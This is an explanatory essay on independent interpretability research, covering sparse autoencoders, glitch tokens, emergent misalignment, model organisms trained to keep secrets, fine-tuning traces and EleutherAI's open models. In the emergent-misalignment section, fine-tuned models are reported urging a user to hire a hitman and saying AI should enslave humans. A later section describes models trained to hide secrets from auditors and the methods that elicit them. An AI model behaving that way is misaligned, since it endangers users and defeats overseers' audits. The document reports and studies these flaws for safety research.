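The L1 penalty matters because a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right code. Since f₁, f₂ and f₃ add up to zero, the code (3, 1, 1) also rebuilds 2f₁ exactly, even though f₂ and f₃ are not present in the input. Its L1 sum is 5, compared with 2 for the correct code, so the correct code gets the smaller penalty.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. A commenter on Conjecture's report illustrated this with a single feature whose true strength is 2, setting α = 1. For a guess g, the loss is (g − 2)² + g, which is lowest at g = 1.5 rather than at the true value. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the report, said that people had seen this shrinkage in practice.

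### The Conjecture report and its replications

All the mathematics came from earlier work. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to images. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen and Yann LeCun, applied it to all the residual-stream layers of a transformer at once. Bricken and colleagues describe the dictionary in that work as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than dimensions. Such a dictionary can find interesting features, but it cannot separate more features than there are dimensions.

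In their September 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues called the recovery of features after training "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem". Later that year at Conjecture, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried one of the simplest methods for it, a sparse autoencoder. They generated artificial activations with 256 dimensions from twice as many known features, placed at random on a sphere. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the autoencoder on these activations without giving it the original features.

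To see whether it had recovered the features, they took each true direction g, found the most similar dictionary direction f, and averaged the similarities:

MMCS = average over g of maxⱼ cos(g, fⱼ)

A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. With a suitable L1 penalty, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. Suitable penalties spanned nearly a factor of ten, and the method still worked with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might find directions that rebuilt the data well but differed from the ones they had put in.

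A real model has no known features to compare against, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of success. The best of these was agreement between dictionaries. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so a small dictionary and a larger one should contain the same directions if both have found the true features. This worked on the toy data. But when they tried it on a six-layer language model they had trained on Wikipedia text, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found anything real.

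Sharkey later wrote in the comments that the autoencoders had probably not been trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that the small model contained over 100,000 features. The report had hedged this estimate heavily, but he thought many people had read too much into it.

After their open replication of the toy experiment in 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs trained a small transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and compared dictionaries of different sizes on it. The features fell into two groups, those with a near-identical match in the larger dictionary and those no more similar to their best match than random directions would be. The average similarity had not shown this split.

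The replication also exposed a mistake in the original. Conjecture's training code divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, so researchers had to search for the right penalty again each time they changed the dictionary size. Sharkey called this "pretty silly" in his comments and credited Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, with spotting it. Riggs then found apparently meaningful features in a six-layer model, including one for dollar signs in mathematical typesetting, and Cunningham added automated scoring. They posted the results as they went, so most of the content of the paper that followed had already been public for months.

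### The 2023 paper on open models

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023. Sharkey, by then at the non-profit Apollo Research, had supervised the project and was the paper's fifth author. The team mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

Their main test scored GPT-4's descriptions of the features. GPT-4 wrote each description from five short passages in which the feature was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in five more such passages and five random ones. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Of the first five features in one layer, the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, when random guessing would score about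 zero.

They scored 150 features from each method and compared the averages. In the early layers, the autoencoder did far better than neurons, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. Its advantage faded with depth until it was about level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. Perhaps autoencoders work less well there, or late features are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. When the team scored features only on random passages, all the scores fell, but the autoencoder kept its lead.

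To test whether the model uses these features, they also patched them on the indirect-object task. In this task a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and saved the feature strengths. They then ran the original sentence, changing only a chosen set F of features:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, for j in F

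Here c̄ⱼ is a feature's strength in the Vanessa sentence and cⱼ is its strength in the Bob sentence. An automated search ranked the features by how far patching each one moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence, measured by KL divergence. At layer 11 the autoencoder needed fewer features and smaller changes than PCA to reach the same result. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the sparser dictionaries also lost more information, so patching all their features still left the predictions further from the target.

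The autoencoder's reconstructions left out a substantial amount of information that the model evidently used. When the team substituted them for the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The method also had trouble with MLP layers, where many dictionary entries never became active on any text. As the team varied α, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no obvious best point. They took this as some evidence that an activation has no single correct decomposition, which would make a model's "true" features harder to find than it first appeared.

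Some features were still very specific. One responded to certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference, about a year and a half after the forum report.

### Anthropic's larger study

On 4 October 2023, soon after the independent team's paper, Anthropic published the study by Bricken and colleagues. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons so they could follow each feature's effect on the output almost directly. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries.

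| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 5 | 24 |
| Model studied | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | 512 MLP neurons |
| Activation vectors for training | 5 to 50 million in most runs, about 7 million for the patching test | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size relative to the layer | 0.5 to 8 times | 1 to 256 times |

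Anthropic used over 1,100 times as many activations as the independent team had used for its patching test. Bricken and colleagues reported a subjective impression that more data made the features "sharper" and easier to interpret. But the independent team had studied deeper models, and Bricken and colleagues cited that work as a reason to believe their own findings would extend beyond one-layer models.

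Anthropic's evidence for individual features was much more thorough. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated one feature. Removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and no single neuron had the same function. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer with a different random starting point produced a closely matching feature, with a correlation of 0.91. The team acknowledged choosing such features because they were easy to check, so they also had a colleague rate a random sample of features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features, which indicated a confident and consistent interpretation, and 0 for neurons, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.

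The main dictionary had 4,096 entries. Replacing the neurons' activity with its reconstruction kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP layer gave to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also split single features into several. With 512 entries, the autoencoder found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. With 4,096 entries it found three, and with 16,384 it found many more. It is therefore hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary.

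Bricken and colleagues credited Conjecture's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches, and called the work by Cunningham and his co-authors a parallel investigation with very similar themes. They also published a replication by Neel Nanda, whom they listed as an external researcher. He reproduced the core results on another one-layer model and released two trained autoencoders. But more than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those detected the same direction, which he couldn't interpret.

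The laboratories would probably have reached this method without the forum report. Anthropic's researchers had named sparse coding as an option in September 2022. Trenton Bricken, whom Conjecture's authors thanked for comments on their draft, had published a related paper on sparse features that year. According to *Towards Monosemanticity*, he was also the first at Anthropic to build sparse autoencoders and argue for using them. Sharkey himself estimated that the report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. The independent work probably did more to widen access to the method. Without it, outsiders might have waited longer for code and for results on models they could download.

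### Larger autoencoders and untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to favour the laboratories. An autoencoder with 100 dictionary entries for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it could cost more than training the model. Conjecture had given the same warning in 2022. In 2024 Adly Templeton's group at Anthropic, Leo Gao's at OpenAI and Tom Lieberum's at Google DeepMind published work on larger autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling them up as one of its two main goals. Meanwhile, open software such as SAELens and the website Neuronpedia made autoencoders easier for outsiders to use.

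In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol reported that autoencoders also score well on untrained networks. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both EleutherAI's saved copies from before training and trained copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. A language model then judged whether the right words had been marked for each feature. The scores for random and trained networks were much closer to each other than to those for the control.

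One reason may be that even a random network treats a repeated word consistently. If "file" always enters as the same vector, an autoencoder can learn a direction for "file", and a language model can easily describe it. Text itself may also have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties of the text and D holds their directions, multiplying by any matrix W gives

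Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are still active, so an autoencoder may recover facts about the text when researchers think they are learning about the model's computation.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023 and come to a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. It found many features for single words, including "file" and "span", but they could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone. Heap and colleagues found some support for this. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few tokens. The two studies are compatible, because training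 seems to change the features in ways that the usual automated scores do not reflect.

### Comparison with simpler methods

A more practical test is whether sparse autoencoders help with a useful task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts the detector had not seen before. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. The probes, which take little compute, did better. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

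Some of that parallel work came from fellowship scholars. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers built on SAE features in difficult conditions and found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods. Kantamneni and Engels did the work in Nanda's group at MATS. At first the autoencoders seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how such gains kept disappearing once the two scholars found a strong enough alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, which makes the negative result more credible.

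In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the same group lists three successes of autoencoders from 2024. One team used features to find and remove bias from classifiers, and another found undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences. A third, with few labelled examples, used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. But each study examined only one case, and some made more demanding comparisons than others.

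Probes also require somebody to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples of it, which autoencoders do not. Bricken and colleagues had no reason to look for three kinds of base64 text, yet their autoencoder separated them. Discovering unexpected features is therefore the most plausible use for autoencoders, but it is hard to test because nobody has a list of what a good search should find.

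### Standing in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made a more fundamental criticism in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the same kind of test as Conjecture, with artificial data whose features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

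This is far below the near-complete recovery that Conjecture reported in 2022. Harder data may explain part of the gap. Conjecture had listed the small number of features in its toy data, only two per dimension, as a possible reason why the data behaved differently from a real model. Together, the two results show that the method can work under favourable conditions and fail badly under others, but they do not establish which conditions real language models resemble.

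Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activity at random values.

| Test | Partly random versions | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

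The last row bears on the best argument for SAEs, which Bricken and colleagues made. They argued that a feature's effect on the model's output was independent evidence, because the autoencoder was not trained on that output. If removing an Arabic feature harms Arabic predictions, the model must be using something along the feature's direction. That argument still holds for a carefully examined feature. But if partly random dictionaries do equally well on a standard test of such effects, a good average score does not show that the autoencoder has found the units the model computes with.

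Researchers therefore need better tests before they can tell whether newer designs are an improvement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to check the tests themselves. The method uses artificial data with 16,384 known features. It also uses 35 trained autoencoders of five designs, three deliberately damaged autoencoders, and an "oracle" that contains the true directions of 4,096 features and reports their exact strengths. A reliable benchmark should rank the oracle above the trained autoencoders and the damaged ones below them.

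## Small experiments by fellowship scholars and forum authors

Some outsiders have asked questions with answers that are easier to check than the features of a sparse autoencoder, such as whether a model can repeat a word, or how training on a particular dataset changes its behaviour. A few people can run such an experiment with an open-weight model or a paid API. Fellowship scholars and forum authors have also used small experiments to develop steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and to show that chat models' refusals depend largely on one direction in their activations.

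### Strings that a model could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a strange failure they found by accident during two months at SERI-MATS, as MATS was then called. They were building a tool that searches for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. As part of this, they clustered GPT's token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its input tokens, and found the token closest to the centre of each cluster. They expected these tokens to reflect the meaning of their clusters, but they kept getting the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were close to the average of all the embeddings.

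They found little explanation in web searches, so they tried the strings on ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". To find out how common the problem was, they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. An automatic comparison ruled out all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to copy 374 of them properly. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, evade the request, insult the user or produce an unrelated word.

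The rest of the vocabulary served as the control. The models repeated nearly all of it, so the wording of the request could not explain the failures. GPT-2 and the open model GPT-J share their vocabulary with GPT-3, so the two scholars could find suspicious strings in downloaded weights and test them on GPT-3, which they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. But OpenAI could change its models without their say, and by 14 February 2023 ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, although GPT-3 still behaved strangely.

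Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, and may use different text for each. The usual algorithm repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, so a username that appears often enough can become a single token. If the developers then leave the pages containing that username out of the training data, the model has a token for it but almost no examples of its use. Many of the strange tokens did seem to come from shop websites, Reddit threads and game logs. But Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why such tokens should lie near the average embedding.

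Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, supplied a reason for the clustering and turned the explanation into an automatic test. Both work at Cohere, a company that trains its own language models. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding e only when the token occurs in the text. If it never occurs, the only influence is weight decay, which shrinks the embedding slightly at each step:

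e ← (1 − ηλ)e

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, for example, 300,000 steps shrink the embedding to about 5% of its original length. Models such as GPT-2 use the same matrix for input and output, so every step also pushes the vectors of absent tokens away from the model's average output. These vectors all move in a similar direction and end up close together.

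Land and Bartolo ranked each model's tokens by one of these two signs, depending on the model's design. They then prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They checked the method on OLMo, whose public training data let them count how often each token had occurred. Testing the whole vocabulary found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were also found by testing only the most suspicious 2%.

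| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |

The last three rows are the best evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's training data causes the problem. EleutherAI used the same dataset to build the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and train the model, and the model has hardly any under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and has many. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* had already noticed that models with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer seemed free of the problem, but the OLMo result shows that the tokenizer alone does not prevent it. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J, but Land and Bartolo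 could not confirm it in GPT-2. Newer models have such tokens too, with 556 confirmed in Llama 3 8B.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley's team fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks answered with insecure code. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and in other answers it said that AI should enslave humans. The team called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

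Comparing the new model with the original shows that the extra training caused the change, but not which part of the training mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits the team with an "intent control", a way to separate the apparent purpose of the insecure code from the code itself. MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026) describes another dataset the team tried, "evil numbers", which contained no code and consisted of number sequences from an AI that had been told to be evil and misaligned. Training on it had a similar effect.

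The 20% figure depends on how the researchers asked their questions. Harmful answers were much more likely when they asked for replies in a programming format such as JSON. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The rate can also be higher in newer models. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts it at 50% for GPT-4.1.

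Betley works at Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, so he counts as independent. However, his team could train GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service. They reduced this dependence on OpenAI by also finding the effect in an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. *Nature* published the study in January 2026, about a year after the first version appeared online.

Researchers call deliberately flawed models like these "model organisms," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 forum post, argued for using them widely in alignment research. A model organism lets researchers study a flaw before it appears in a deployed system. Because researchers know which flaw they put in, they can also check whether a detection method finds it.

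Turner and colleagues built smaller organisms for emergent misalignment, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, and found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It appeared even when they trained only a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter leaves the model's original weights W alone and adds a small trained correction, which at rank 1 consists of just two vectors, a and b:

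W′x = Wx + (a·x)b

The adapter computes how far an activation x points along a vector a, and adds that much of a second vector b to the output. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million, so researchers have far less to search through for the cause.

Later groups have used the same three kinds of advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three model organisms, each trained on one kind of advice, that each gave 1,344 answers to questions outside their training topic. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model trained on medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

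OpenAI followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers also found the effect in models without safety training and during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They traced much of the misalignment to a feature representing a "toxic persona", and could increase or reduce it by strengthening or suppressing such features. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment.

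Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn supported this explanation with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The explanation has come from a laboratory and universities, although researchers outside the laboratories made the original discovery.

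### Models trained to keep a secret

Emergent misalignment is easy to notice because the answers are so bad. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied how to uncover information that a model uses but does not disclose. They trained three kinds of model organism.

| | Taboo | Secret instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
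| Secret | A word, such as "gold" | An instruction encoded in Base64 | Whether the user is male or female |
| How the model uses it | Gives hints about the word | Follows the instruction | Gives advice suited to that gender |
| Main training examples | 300 conversations | 43,000 | 500 |

The researchers used additional examples to train each model to keep its secret when asked directly. Their first check was whether the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the starting model with the secret in its prompt. Without the secret, the starting model did no better, or only slightly better, than chance.

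A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a detection tool. The most effective tools needed no access to the internals of the model keeping the secret. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of that model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had it write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and instruction models, though a random guess about gender would be right half the time. On Taboo, hardly anything worked when the researchers asked for the word directly, although asking in another language helped.

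The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. Both tools worked better on ordinary questions that required the model to use the secret. They gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the starting model, so the useful signal must have come from the training.

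Cywiński, an independent researcher affiliated with the Warsaw University of Technology and the IDEAS Research Institute, did most of the work, including running the experiments, as a MATS scholar. Two of his six co-authors, Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks, were at Anthropic. They came up with the secret-instruction model, and Marks was one of the project's two main advisers.

An earlier draft overstated how well the internal tools worked. Its Taboo and gender models were trained only on examples related to their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. For the later version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

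### Traces of narrow training

They made this change because of another MATS project. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong such traces can be. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the result:

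δⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the fine-tuned model − hⱼ of the original model)

Averaging mostly cancels the differences specific to each text and leaves whatever fine-tuning changed across all texts. The researchers read these vectors with the logit lens and Patchscopes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Adding the vectors back into the model at greater strength made it write text resembling its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista.

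They then gave GPT-5 the results and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 could also query the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of times. The test covered 33 organisms built on seven models, including some from Turner's and Cywiński's groups. A second language model graded the answers.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Questions allowed | Broad purpose identified | Many details identified |
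|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues took this more as a warning about the organisms than as a success for their method. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking whatever the text. When the researchers removed this tendency, the models predicted the fine-tuning data worse, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, a sign of overfitting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

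Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose. The team recommended adding as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring that the model still learns the intended behaviour. In their tests, one of the models learned it less well with the added data.

Julian Minder led the project and ran all the experiments. He lists an address at EPFL, a Swiss university, and had a PhD fellowship, so he was an academic working outside the laboratories. Neel Nanda was again one of the advisers.

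### Whether artificial flaws are too easy to find

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London research programme, with Stefan Heimersheim as their mentor. One of the four junior authors also lists the University of Cambridge as an affiliation. They trained 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

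For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Without this step, a model might be easier to interpret just because it had learned the quirk better. In the most realistic method, they mixed examples of the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used in its original training. According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, a forum post about an earlier version of the study, the quirk examples made up less than 2.5% of the data.

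The training method greatly affected how easily a tool could find the same quirk, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the trained organisms, but only 10.8% for those made with the realistic method. The researchers trained 96 more models on answers written by other organisms or by models prompted to show the quirk. When the answers came from trained organisms, the oracle's average was 16.3%.

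The study also casts doubt on the advice to mix in unrelated data. In eight comparisons that used equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, mixing made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a later study of medical models, recommends against mixing in chat data at all. The disagreement may come from the different quirks, models and measures, and nobody has yet found a recipe that reliably produces a realistic model organism. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that training a flaw into a model may also make it less coherent and less capable in unrelated ways, so that it no longer resembles anything a company would deploy.

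These objections matter most for claims that a tool can find hidden behaviour. They matter much less for the discovery of emergent misalignment, which was based on what the models wrote, or of glitch tokens, which nobody planted.

### From a small model to a frontier one

In each experiment, the researchers could repeat a cheap measurement many times and compare it with an obvious control, such as the original model or the rest of the vocabulary. The effects were also large and unexpected enough to notice without subtle statistics. Experiments like these suit people with little money, but they are more likely to find striking failures than gradual or rare ones, which may matter just as much in practice.

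A model organism can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one does not, as a commenter on *Three types of model organism* noted. The post describes a way to get more out of the method by deliberately making the flaw harder to find or remove than a natural one would be. A technique that works in this worst case should also work in easier ones. But this inference requires a good reason to think that the artificial flaw is harder, and evidence from *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that many existing artificial flaws are easier.

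Frontier models are trained in several stages on varied data, often with long periods of reinforcement learning. Cywiński and colleagues gave each of their models its secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and warn that a secret acquired more naturally might be spread more widely through the network. Comparing activations also requires a version of the model from before the flaw appeared. An auditor of a frontier model may not have one, and Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked worse without it. A misalignment rate of 20% or 50% after training on insecure code also cannot predict how often ordinary commercial training produces the same problem.

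Laboratories still find model organisms useful. Anthropic once had four teams investigate a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that methods from this exercise informed the company's later audits of production models, and they released an open replication. A forum commenter estimates in *constructing good auditing test beds has been a huge pain* that the original took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that a new one of similar quality might take 1.5 to 3 months.

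## Open models released by EleutherAI

Independent researchers who want to train a model organism or read a residual stream need a model that someone else has trained. In mid-2020 they had few to choose from. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, but it offered GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, only through its own interface. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman, now one of EleutherAI's leaders, said that the founders thought this had stifled research on the technology's limits and biases. They set out to make a public equivalent.

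### Volunteers and borrowed chips

EleutherAI's *Year One* (2021) traces the project to a half-joking exchange on another Discord server. Connor Leahy still had access to many TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. In July 2020 he and a few others opened their own server to see what they could do with these chips, though they did not expect to get very far.

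Phang, Bradley and colleagues write in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server and read nearly all of its channels. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers in public, and then asked for a share of the group's computers. Projects started quickly this way, but unpaid members lost interest or delivered late, and competitors could read an idea and publish it first.

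CoreWeave, the second lender, promised in January 2021 to provide enough graphics processors, free of charge, to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, publish the model's weights, and try to make a compressed version that was cheaper to run.

### From the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers collected their own. *The Pile* (2021) describes the result, 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, legal documents, code and emails from the energy company Enron.

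EleutherAI's first large models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members thought of them as practice and left them on hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021. The public interest surprised the group. While a global chip shortage held up CoreWeave's processors, members used spare TPUs to train GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest in size.

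GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report training the model on 96 Nvidia A100 processors. They believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, every 1,000 steps. According to EleutherAI, the run crashed more than once because these copies filled the disks. The group offered the checkpoints to anyone who asked, but about a year later it had received no serious requests.

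After the release, between April and July 2022, EleutherAI led very little research of its own. Several leaders had left for Conjecture, OpenAI and other employers. Biderman concluded that it was very hard to keep volunteers while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. She spent the summer planning the change to a non-profit institute with paid staff, and activity picked up from August with support from Stability AI. Other developers had caught up by the end of 2022, when GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among public language models and the largest matched GPT-3. Researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for large models, so it could build models designed for experiments.

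### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. They prioritized consistency over performance, but the models still scored about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

All eight sizes share one basic design and were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can vary the size of the model while holding most other things constant. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and EleutherAI's software can reconstruct exactly which ones. A researcher can therefore look up what text a model had been trained on by any point, and compare a small and a large model that had been trained on the same text.

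The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one after every thousand steps up to 143,000. Researchers can use these to find out when an ability appears, or to retrain a model from a checkpoint on different data. Heap and colleagues relied on the checkpoints from before training. Earlier model families had far fewer checkpoints. The table gives the number for the model with the fewest in each family.

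| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 125 million | 20 billion | 30 |
| OPT | 125 million | 175 billion | 2 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 176 billion | 8 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 12 billion | 154 |

Training one set of eight Pythia models took 136,070 hours of A100 time. The team trained two sets, noticed small inconsistencies in the settings, and trained both again, for a total of 544,280 hours on computers provided by Stability AI. Researchers with small budgets could study Pythia because Stability AI had already paid for this training.

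Even this budget did not cover training each model several times from different random starting points. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 repetitions would cost about $10 million. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether an oddity in one Pythia model is a general pattern or a chance result of that training run.

### When a model memorises its training text

Several members of the team expected models to memorise more of the text used late in training, because less training remains to turn it into more general knowledge. If so, a developer could protect private text by putting it near the beginning of the training data.

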